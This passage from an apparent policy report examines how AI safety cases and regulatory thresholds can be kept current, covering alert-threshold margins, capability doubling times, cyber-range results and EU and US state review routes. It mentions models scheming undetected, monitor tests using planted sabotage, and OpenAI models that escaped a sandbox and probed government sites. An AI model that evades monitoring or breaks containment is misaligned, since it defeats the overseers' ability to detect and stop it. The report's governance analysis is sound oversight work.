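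*Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* proposes a dynamic safety case management system. Like safety performance indicators, it would link the claims in a safety case to current measurements. It would also use "checkable safety arguments", which are meant to make parts of this checking systematic. For example, if a case claims that a model cannot write working malware, a new test result could trigger an alert to the staff responsible for that claim and for every conclusion that depends on it.

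Lee and colleagues build on this with three software tools. Developers would use a builder to update the case after each round of design or testing. Regulators or accredited auditors would use a validator to check that the evidence is authentic and complete. A registry would store approved versions so an oversight body could see what changed between them.

#### Comparing each version with the last

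Comparing a new model with the old one could save its developer a lot of work. If the two differ only in their knowledge of French law, the developer can probably reuse the evidence about biological weapons after a few checks. Comparison also helps when nobody can say how much risk is acceptable, because the developer only has to show that the new model is no riskier than the old one.

Comparing a new system with an old one works only if the old one was acceptable. Lee and colleagues note that developers often compare AI with existing people or software that nobody formally certified. Small increases in risk can also add up. If a comparison cannot detect an increase of less than 10%, eight releases in a row that are each 9% riskier than the last would all pass, and together they would nearly double the risk. Developers should therefore also compare each version with a fixed reference, such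 as the last model that had a full safety case.

It is also hard to tell which parts of a safety case an update affects. Barrett and colleagues warn that evidence for one version guarantees nothing about the next unless the developer controls changes and repeats the relevant tests. A small amount of extra training can affect behaviour in areas that seem unrelated, so reusing evidence is riskier for an AI model than for a machine with separate parts.

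#### Updating confidence while the system runs

A more mathematical approach treats confidence in each claim as a number that changes with experience. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, divide confidence into belief that the claim is true (b), disbelief (d) and uncertainty (u), which add up to 1. With r observations that support the claim and s that count against it:

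b = r / (r + s + 2)

d = s / (r + s + 2)

u = 2 / (r + s + 2)

Uncertainty therefore falls as observations accumulate, whether they support or contradict the claim. In Herd and Heinemann's example, a vision system detected 2,334 traffic cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. They then add some uncertainty by hand, because the test images may not represent real roads.

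While the vehicle drives, software counts violations, which occur when the system misses too many nearby cones. A period without violations gradually raises confidence, but a violation immediately moves some of the belief to disbelief. If the software simply added up all the observations, confidence would change too slowly, as an invented AI example shows.

Suppose a company tests its monitoring by planting 98 fake sabotage attempts, and the monitor catches 97. Belief in the claim that the monitor works is then 0.97. After a model update, the company plants 18 more attempts, and the monitor catches only 12. Belief based only on the new model's results is 0.60. But if the company pools all 116 attempts, belief is still 0.92, because the old successes hide most of the decline. An immediate penalty to belief would reveal the problem sooner.

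This method suits claims that a company can check often and objectively. In the simulation, the software had the exact position of every cone. The planted attempts also work because the company knows the right answer. The method is much less suitable for the claim that a model is not scheming. A model that hid its scheming successfully would cause no recorded violations, so the company's confidence in the claim would rise the longer the scheming went undetected.

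The method also assumes that separate periods of observation are independent. Copies of one AI model share the same weights and may all fail in the same way, so a million uneventful conversations could provide much less evidence than a million independent observations.

#### What people have tried

Most of these ideas have not had a real trial on a frontier model:

| Approach | How far it has got |
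|---|---|
| Dynamic safety case management system | Concept |
| Builder, validator and registry | Design |
| Reusable templates, including one for model updates | Lee and colleagues applied their approach to a government system that evaluates tenders |
| Running updates of confidence | Herd and Heinemann tested them in a driving simulation |
| Repeated risk reports with outside review | In use for Anthropic's frontier models |

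The last approach is the least automated, but it has produced the most useful evidence about frontier models. METR has also tried it across companies in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. The report states that it covers 16 February to 16 March, so readers know which period its conclusions describe. METR published it in May, and three weeks later reported that Mythos 5 had solved tasks beyond the ability of any earlier public model it had tested.

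### Will companies write strong safety cases at all?

Maintaining safety cases matters only if companies write good ones. Critics doubt that companies will produce high-assurance cases, which would show in detail that the chance of catastrophe is very small, perhaps well under 1%.

This objection is partly technical. A company would have to rule out scheming, or show that its safeguards would stop a schemer, and also protect the model's weights from the most capable government hackers. It might be fairly sure that a model is safe and still be unable to prove it to that standard. The objection is also commercial, because the proof could take years and competitors would continue in the meantime. A company that sees itself as more responsible than its rivals may conclude that pausing would make the world less safe.

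The evidence so far mostly supports the objection. Barrett and colleagues found that DeepMind's safety case had no quantified risk target, and METR found that Anthropic's report was not enough to confidently rule out misalignment. Neither company had to stop using its models as a result. A law requiring an approved safety case before release would change the commercial incentives, but it would not solve the technical problem.

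Ryan Greenblatt, one of the critics whom Feakins and colleagues discuss, thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence about risk instead of writing safety cases. He worries that writing a safety case distorts people's judgement, because they start from the conclusion that the system is safe. The Nimrod's safety case had this fault. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case consists largely of collecting evidence about risks throughout development. The two positions are closer than they sound, but a document that openly reported a 5% chance of disaster would meet Greenblatt's demand for evidence and still fail as a safety case. Such a document would be more useful than a confident safety case that nobody could check.

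In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI nevertheless announced that it had introduced safety cases, and that it requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. This partly answers the complaint that developers assess only finished products, because the reviews also cover models that the public may never see. But these reviews alone would not catch a safety case that becomes invalid after release, when the model gets better tools or users discover a new way to prompt it.

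## How much margin does a requirement need, and when should it be reviewed?

If a safety case is valid for only a few months, its developer needs a warning before it expires, which an alert threshold provides. The gap between that threshold and the dangerous level should depend on how fast the capability grows, how often anyone checks it and how long a response takes.

### The basic rule

Suppose a capability doubles every T months and reviews are R months apart. Once a review shows that a model is above the alert threshold, the developer needs L months to confirm the result and put stronger safeguards in place.

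In the worst case, a model scores just below the threshold at one review and passes it the next day. Nobody notices for R months, and the safeguards take another L months. Over that time the capability doubles (R + L)/T times. If A is the alert threshold and D is the dangerous level, the safeguards are ready in time only if:

A ≤ D × 2<sup>−(R + L)/T</sup>

If reviews happen every six months and responding takes three months, R + L is nine months. If the capability doubles every seven months, the alert threshold can be at most 41% of the dangerous level. If it doubles every 3.6 months, the limit is about 18%.

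Overestimating T, the time capability takes to double, can remove the warning. Suppose a regulator assumes seven months and sets the line at 41% of the dangerous level, but the true doubling time is 3.6 months. A model just under the line then reaches the dangerous level in about 4.6 months, before the next review. At the six-month review, the model is 30% above the dangerous level, and when the safeguards are ready three months later, it is at 2.3 times that level.

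| Months between reviews | Months to respond | Highest safe threshold, T = 7 | Highest safe threshold, T = 3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 23% | 6% |
| 6 | 3 | 41% | 18% |
| 6 | 1 | 50% | 26% |
| 3 | 3 | 55% | 31% |
| 1 | 3 | 67% | 46% |

Shortening the response by a month helps as much as shortening the time between reviews by a month, so building safeguards in advance can make up for less frequent reviews. With a 41% threshold and a doubling time of 3.6 months, the time between reviews and the response time together can't exceed 4.6 months. Time spent confirming that a model has crossed the threshold counts toward that total. METR took 16 weeks to publish its view on whether Anthropic's models had crossed an early warning threshold, and a delay that long would leave about four weeks for everything else.

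### Where the doubling time comes from

The best-documented estimates of T come from METR's time horizons. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that the model completes half the time. They timed people with relevant expertise on software and research tasks, and then gave AI models the same tasks. The method fits a curve of this form to each model's results:

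chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>β</sup>)

Here t is the time a human needs for a task, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is one hour and β is 1, the model completes 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

In March 2025, METR found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but that figure is now out of date. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and found faster growth for recent models. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

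| METR estimate | Doubling time | Highest safe threshold, R = 6 and L = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025, models since 2019 | About 7 months | 41% |
| January 2026, models since 2023 | 131 days | 23% |
| January 2026, models since 2024 | 89 days | 12% |
| November 2026 | About 3.6 months | 18% |

The choice of tasks affects the result. For models since 2023, the old tasks gave a doubling time of 165 days instead of 131, which would allow a threshold of 32% instead of 23%.

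Other possible errors affect the estimated pace of progress less than the estimated ability of any one model. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A change of up to 10% in the 3.6-month doubling time would put the threshold between 15% and 21%. But a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If a test understates a model's ability by that much, the 18% threshold has to fall to 8%.

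The uncertainty about a single model can exceed the whole margin. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), METR researcher Ajeya Cotra discusses METR's estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon, which was about 12 hours with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 12 times the bottom, a difference of about 13 months of progress at the current pace. The interval was wide because the model could do most of the tasks. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described even the expanded task set as nearly saturated by February.

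### Does the trend apply to other dangers?

METR's tasks are mostly software tasks, and nobody has shown that the ability to design a pathogen or deceive an overseer grows at the same rate. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI progress is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check answers and developers can easily use reinforcement learning. In METR's November update, models did worse at tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

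Results from real work are even further from the trend. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with horizons inferred from a general benchmark index. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own measurements and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of that gap may come from inferring horizons from the index, since Naam did not use horizons that METR had measured directly. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied.

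How well METR's pace applies to a safety requirement depends on whether the dangerous task is more like a benchmark or more like office work. An attempt to break into a computer either succeeds or fails, and the attacker can usually tell which, so the pace is a reasonable first guess for cyberattacks. It is a much weaker guess for dangers that depend on laboratory skill or on judging people.

Human task time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that every doubling in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans two minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.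 Models passed through the easier range between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, so estimates that start in 2023 may overstate how fast models will progress through the harder range.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more broadly that AI capability, unlike temperature, has no scale with equal steps. If so, "41% of the dangerous level" has a clear meaning for a time horizon but not for skill in virology. The rule can still work if the regulator states the margin in months. The alert threshold is then any level that models are likely to reach at least R + L months before the dangerous one. This requires a ranking of models and a forecast of dates, but no percentages.

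The forecast is still hard to get right. In January 2026 Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest time horizon at the end of the year. By early March Opus 4.6 had led her to consider this much too conservative. In November METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours, close to her original forecast, for public models on a new and harder set of tasks. The two sets of tasks aren't strictly comparable, but a regulator who had rewritten a threshold in March might have had to rewrite it again in November.

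T could also shrink between reviews if AI speeds up AI research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times. Outsiders can't check this estimate properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

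If the doubling time T fell from 3.6 months to 1.8 after six of the nine months, the capability would double 3.3 times instead of 2.5, and the highest safe threshold would be 10% instead of 18%.

### When a test result jumps from none to all

The formula assumes smooth growth, but some of the most important test results in 2026 did not improve smoothly. AISI uses simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, to test whether a model can carry out a whole attack on its own. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model was the first to finish it, in three of ten attempts. The model failed to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment.

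Other models soon did as well or better. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also completed The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten.

Those networks were small and weakly defended, so AISI spent five months building a harder one, called Zero Energy. It followed many good security practices, and nobody had deliberately left a way in. The results are in Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*:

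| OpenAI model | Completed runs in which it succeeded | Median cost of success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | $168 |

AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer".

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't reflect public use. Nobody was defending the network during the tests, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on the same range, so OpenAI's models still improved greatly from one generation to the next.

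The success rate went straight from zero to 100%, so no alert threshold based on it could have given advance warning. One explanation is that a long attack succeeds only if every step does. If a model has a 90% chance of completing each of 32 independent steps, it completes all 32 only 3% of the time. At 98% per step, it succeeds 52% of the time. Real steps are not independent, and a model can retry the ones it fails, but the example shows how steady improvement on each step can cause a sudden jump in the overall success rate.

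Tests with partial scores are more useful as warnings. Claude Opus 4.6 never completed The Last Ones in AISI's tests, but it averaged 16 of the 32 steps, so an alert set at 41% of the steps would have gone off before any model finished. The warning would have been short, because Anthropic announced Mythos Preview only about two months after releasing Opus 4.6.

Partial scores also rose more gradually between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, found that the success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenges in the most difficult category.

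Even the scores that rose gradually moved a long way in one release, with a single new model raising the score on Irregular's easy challenges 4.5-fold. If a new model can do that, an alert threshold above about 22% of the dangerous score may give no warning, however often reviews take place, because the score could go from below the threshold to the dangerous level in one release. Developers therefore have to test each new model before anyone uses it, as well as at fixed dates. Testing only when cyber training changes would be too narrow because, as The Decoder reports, AISI sees cyberattack skill increasingly emerging as a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy.

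### Company and EU schedules

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, contained a version of the margin rule, with progress measured in "effective compute" (training compute adjusted for better algorithms). The company planned to test its models after every fourfold increase and keep a sixfold buffer below the dangerous level, which left room for a further 1.5-fold increase while it responded. OpenAI's draft framework of December 2023 called for tests at every doubling of effective compute. In May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase and every three months of fine-tuning.

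The companies have since moved away from fixed multiples of compute. This is understandable, given how much reinforcement learning can add for little compute, but the newer rules are harder for an outsider to check:

- **Anthropic** committed in February 2026 to publishing a risk report every three to six months.
- **OpenAI's** Preparedness Framework, in the April 2025 version, ties its tests to major releases and to updates that bring unexpectedly large gains. The company reviews the framework itself at least once a year.
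- **Google DeepMind's** Frontier Safety Framework, in the September 2025 version, calls for regular tests with alert thresholds, which should show when a model might reach a dangerous level before the next test. This is the margin rule in words, but the company has not published values for R, L or T.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. A company that signs it must update the safety report on its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a more capable model will replace the current one within a month. It must also reassess its overall safety framework every 12 months.

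If capability doubles every 3.6 months, it grows 3.2-fold in six months and tenfold in 12. The fixed review dates are therefore a last resort, and most of the protection has to come from reviews triggered by events. Under the Code, a company must update its report early if it has reason to believe that its safety justification no longer holds, for instance because a serious incident has occurred or users have given the model new tools.

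The Code also requires companies to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier of systemic risk any of their models has reached. Companies define these tiers themselves, usually by capability. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions and uncertainties.

A company can use a forecast like this as an alert. Suppose it sees a 10% chance of reaching the next tier within five months and a 50% chance within a year. If its reviews and response together take nine months, waiting until close to the median date would risk reaching the tier before the safeguards are ready. If it considers a 10% chance of being late unacceptable, it should start building the safeguards now. The Code requires a safety margin when companies judge whether a risk is acceptable, but it does not set the size of the margin or the probability that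 should prompt action.

A review trigger worked in practice at OpenAI in August 2026. After a few days of tests on Astra, a model still in development, the company concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability, the highest level in its framework. It published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) the next day. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and extended its monitoring to all uses of the model as an agent.

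The wording rightly placed the burden of proof on showing that the model was below the threshold. OpenAI could not show this, so it acted without waiting for proof that the model was above the threshold. AISI's results on Zero Energy supported the rating almost four months later. A developer that had waited for those results would have used up the whole three-month response time in the example above before acting.

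### Assumption-Based Planning

A margin protects against growth in something the developer already measures. To find the other assumptions a requirement depends on, a regulator could use Assumption-Based Planning, a method that the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed for the US Army. James Dewar and colleagues described it in 1993. It starts with an existing plan and asks what would have to be true for the plan to work:

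1. List the plan's assumptions, including those nobody wrote down.
2. Pick out those that are load-bearing, meaning that the plan would have to change substantially if they failed, and vulnerable, meaning that they could plausibly fail during the life of the plan.
3. Choose signposts, which are events or measurements that indicate an assumption is becoming weaker.
4. Take shaping actions, which make the assumption more likely to hold.
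5. Take hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

Signposts resemble the Pentagon's critical intelligence parameters, but they need not be numbers.

Take a requirement that lets a developer offer a model to anyone with an account, because the model cannot break into a well-defended company network without help. At least three of its assumptions are both load-bearing and vulnerable:

| Assumption | Signpost | Shaping action | Hedging action |
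|---|---|---|---|
| The model cannot complete an attack on its own | It completes a set share of the steps in a test range | Limit the tools and running time available to ordinary accounts | Build identity checks and a restricted version before release |
| Failure in tests reflects a lack of ability | A new prompt or tool sharply raises an old model's score | Pay outside testers to find better prompts | Keep the power to withdraw access quickly |
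| Companies repair serious flaws before attackers can use them | Attackers start exploiting new flaws within days | Give defenders early access to the model | Agree in advance how to warn the organisations most at risk |

The assumption that most customers are honest businesses could stop being true, but the safety requirements may not depend on it. One determined attacker could do serious harm even if most customers were honest, so the developer does not need to spend much effort tracking this assumption.

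The table also shows how shaping differs from hedging. Early access for defenders, a shaping action, makes the third assumption last longer but doesn't help a company that attackers have already reached. The restricted version, a hedge, shortens L, which lets the developer use a higher alert threshold, but it doesn't slow the model's progress.

Signposts need a margin too. If the identity checks take three months to build, a signpost that appears one month before the model becomes dangerous is too late. AISI's experience suggests using several signposts, since a developer watching only for completed attacks on Zero Energy would have had no warning before GPT-6 Astra succeeded on every attempt.

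The first step is the method's weakest because planners are bad at noticing their own assumptions. It can help to ask people who did not write the requirement how it might fail, but planners cannot know whether their list of assumptions is complete.

### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

Some assumptions fail in ways that no one can anticipate when scheduling reviews. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. The incident involved agents probing government websites, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. The containment assumption that failed was that a model in training could reach only the systems its developers intended. A review of the models' capabilities might not have tested that assumption.

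In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused some frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment it was supposed to stay in. This was the company's second pause in three months. OpenAI's response to the first incident evidently did not make containment reliable, although the second may have had a different technical cause.

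During the second pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, and called full safety cases "an aspirational north star". OpenAI later described the new controls in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, 59 days after the pause began. Training now runs without a live internet connection. A job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and a central system can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

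Automatic detection reduces R for the containment assumption from months to seconds, as long as the monitor works. Pausing stops the model's capability from growing while staff repair the safeguards, so L drops out of the exponent in the margin rule. With reviews every six months and a doubling time of 3.6 months, these controls would raise the highest safe threshold for a model in training from 18% to 31%.

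That benefit depends on the developer pausing as soon as the alert comes, and both of OpenAI's pauses were voluntary. A pause also doesn't affect models that competitors are training or that the public already uses. For those, a regulator has to assume that growth continues throughout the response.

### What extra caution costs

An alert threshold that is too low makes developers pay for safeguards before they need them. If a regulator sets the threshold at 18% but the capability doubles every seven months, a model crosses it 17.5 months before becoming dangerous, and the safeguards arrive 8.5 months earlier than they would with a 41% threshold. If the regulator chooses 41% and the true doubling time is 3.6 months, the public can be unprotected for up to 4.4 months.

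A regulator can compare the two errors. Let p be the probability of the faster growth, c the cost of a month of unnecessary safeguards and h the expected harm from a month without necessary ones. In the worst case for timing, the lower threshold is the better choice if:

h/c > (8.5/4.4) × (1 − p)/p

If the two growth rates are equally likely, the lower threshold is better when a month of exposure does at least about twice as much harm as a month of unnecessary safeguards. If fast growth has only a 10% chance, exposure has to be about 17 times as harmful. The harm from a large-scale cyberattack or an epidemic could easily exceed that ratio, but the harm from an occasional rude chatbot answer would not, so it doesn't justify the same margin.

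Good tests also take a long time to build and may not last. Zero Energy took five months to make, and models beat it the first time AISI used it. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a test that takes five months to build and must stay useful for another six needs a ceiling about eight times the best current model's level. The long tasks this requires are hard to calibrate. As of January 2026, METR had timed humans on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. Timing two experts on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of work.

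More frequent reviews allow a higher threshold but can wear out the people who do them. Anthropic lengthened its testing interval from three months to six in October 2024, partly to avoid rushed work that would not bring out a model's full abilities. A team that runs the same tests every month and almost always reports no change may also stop looking carefully.

Companies can do less work by running short automated tests every month and doing a full review only when a test gives an alert. With a three-month response and a doubling time of 3.6 months, monthly checks allow a threshold of 46%, compared with 18% for checks every six months. The EU Code already provides for lighter evaluations like these during development, at points the company sets by time, compute or stage of training.

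Short tests will give more false alarms. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a developer that tests monthly has a 46% chance of at least one in a year. If the developer repeated the test the same week and called a full review only after a second alarm, the chance of an unnecessary review in a year would be about 3%, if the errors are independent. The repeat should use different tasks, because a flaw in the first set would probably produce the same error again.

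## Who should be able to change a requirement, and how quickly?

A review that finds a requirement out of date helps only if someone then changes it. Depending on the requirement, that may be a legislature, a regulator or the company that has to comply. The routes differ in how long they take and in who can stop a bad change:

| Route | Who decides | Time needed | Evidence required | Main safeguard |
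|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU delegated act | European Commission | Up to three or six months after adoption, plus drafting | Change is necessary to reflect the state of the art | Parliament or Council can block it |
| EU legislation | Parliament and Council, on a Commission proposal | About eight months for the Digital Omnibus | No fixed standard | Both institutions must agree |
| US state review clause | State legislature, after an agency's report | A report each year, but no deadline for acting on it | Agency's view of recent developments | Legislature has to pass a bill |
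| Company framework | The company | No minimum | Company's own justification | Publication |
| White House accord | Companies and the administration | About three months from signing to the first deadline | None set by law | Outside auditors |
| Pre-approved plan for a medical device | Device maker, within limits the regulator has approved | As soon as the change passes its tests | Test results that meet criteria agreed in advance | New application for anything outside the plan |

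### Delegated acts

The European Commission can change the EU's compute threshold by delegated act, a measure it adopts itself under powers given to it by Parliament and the Council (the member states' governments). The EU AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when this is necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because algorithms or hardware have become more efficient. The Commission notes that it could adjust the number or add further thresholds. Most other parts of the Act can change only through full legislation.

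The European Commission's *Article 97* gives the procedure, as amended in July 2026:

1. The Commission consults experts from each member state.
2. It adopts the act and notifies Parliament and the Council at the same time.
3. Either institution can object within three months, and either can extend that period by another three.
4. If neither objects, the act enters into force. It can do so earlier if both say that they won't object.

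The EU treaties make it fairly hard to block an act by the Commission. Parliament needs a majority of all its members, so an absent member in effect supports the Commission, and the Council needs a qualified majority. Parliament and the Council can't edit the text, but either can revoke the Commission's power at any time, which gives the Commission a reason to avoid changes they would strongly dislike. The power lasts for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects.

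The three-month wait is similar to the 60 to 180 days that Congress imposed on changes to the notification level for supercomputer exports. The wait matters if a capability doubles every 3.6 months, because the capability would then grow 1.8-fold in three months. But it is a small part of the delay so far, since the Commission has had the power to change the threshold for 28 months and apparently has not used it.

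One reason may be that nothing forces the Commission to decide. It must check every year whether the list of high-risk uses needs changing (European Commission, 2025), but Article 51 sets no date for checking the threshold and doesn't define what evidence would make a change "necessary". *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) finds that other prominent frameworks also leave this evidence undefined, and argues that this has advantages because regulators can respond to kinds of evidence that nobody predicted. That is true, but it also leaves regulators free not to respond to any evidence.

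### Full legislation and the Digital Omnibus

The Digital Omnibus on AI shows how quickly full legislation can pass when everyone faces a deadline. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, and it amended the AI Act in 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists the later votes and the date of the act.

| Date | Step | Days since proposal |
|---|---|---|
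| 16 June 2026 | Parliament adopts its position | 209 |
| 29 June 2026 | Council approves | 222 |
| 8 July 2026 | Date of the final act | 231 |
| 27 July 2026 | Amendments in force | 250 |

The original Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force. The Omnibus, which was much narrower, took 250 days. It had to be in force by 2 August 2026, when the rules for many high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, were due to apply, and it entered into force six days before that deadline. A capability with a doubling time of 3.6 months would have grown almost fivefold in those 250 days.

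According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Omnibus postponed those rules by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. Systems built into products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028. The Omnibus also added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Legislators can therefore loosen one part of a law and tighten another at the same time, which the Commission cannot easily do with a delegated act that changes a single number.

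The postponement happened mainly because companies still lacked the technical standards they needed to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, says the Commission asked two European standards bodies for these standards in May 2023. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

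A law that leaves technical detail to a separate standard depends on the people who write that standard, which complicates the case for modular rules. When the writers were late, Parliament and the Council had to change the law anyway.

### Review clauses in three American states

California, New York and Illinois all define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and all three laws require a state agency to report regularly on whether the law needs updating. The details are in California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* (part of SB 53), New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The Illinois entry below follows the version that the state Senate passed, and later amendments may have changed it.

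| State | First report due | Who writes it | What it must contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 1 January 2027 | Department of Technology | Whether and how to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer |
| New York | From 1 January 2028 | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Safety incidents, relevant developments and recommended updates, "if any" |
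| Illinois | 1 January 2029 | Emergency management agency, with the attorney general | Much the same as in New York |

All three reports are annual after that. California's clause is the strongest because the department has to examine the definitions every year, whereas the other two agencies could report on incidents and recommend nothing. Illinois has the longest wait for its first report. Its law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, and the report is due two years later. A capability that doubles every 3.6 months would grow about a hundredfold in those two years.

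The agencies' reports can't change the definition, and the legislatures don't have to respond to them. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have let the attorney general redefine "large developer" from 2027, according to a California Legislature analysis. A later analysis by the Legislature describes a weaker arrangement, in which the Department of Technology only advises. New York's new office can also write regulations, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), but the 10<sup>26</sup> figure is in the statute, so changing it probably requires a new law.

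California also tells the department to consider whether a developer can work out before training if the law will cover its model, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. These criteria are sensible, but they all favour training compute over capability tests. The department may therefore find it easier to recommend a new compute threshold than a better measure.

State legislatures can act quickly once they agree. New York replaced the whole text of its RAISE Act in 78 days, from the amending bill's introduction on 8 January 2026 to its becoming law on 27 March, according to LegiPlex (2026). That is shorter than the normal objection period for an EU delegated act. But New York governors often sign a bill on the understanding that legislators will amend it soon afterwards, so much of the negotiation probably happened before the 78 days began.

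### Companies that rewrite their own rules

A company can change its own safety framework whenever it likes. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it added a clause allowing it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. In the same revision, OpenAI removed persuasion from the capabilities the framework tracks, leaving it to other company policies.

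A reasonable argument for the clause is that one company's restraint may protect nobody if a dangerous capability is already available elsewhere. But OpenAI decides whether the conditions hold, and it would probably be losing customers to a competitor's release when it decided. The clause also weakens OpenAI's assurance to rivals, since each company's requirements may then depend on the least careful company.

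New state laws make these frameworks more binding, but companies can still rewrite them. From January 2027, a large developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty in New York of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation. It must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version and a justification. SB 315 contains the same 30-day rule.

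The company does not have to give notice before a change or get anyone's approval. It could apparently weaken a safeguard, release a model the next day and explain the change the following month. Illinois's annual audits would not prevent this, because the auditor checks whether the company complied with the law and its framework, and does not have to judge whether the framework is still strict enough.

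The White House accord that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026 is also voluntary, but the government helps set its terms. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

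The first deadline falls 93 days after the signing, much sooner than would be possible through most legislation. The administration and the companies can presumably revise the commitments just as quickly, and no legislature has to approve the revision. The auditors are a useful check only if the standards are demanding, and the standards come a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors.

### Approving changes in advance

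Medical device makers can get permission for a change before they make it. In the United States, a company that significantly changes an authorised device normally has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again, which is a poor fit for AI software that its maker retrains every few months. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device, and two years later the agency published final guidance on these plans for AI devices.

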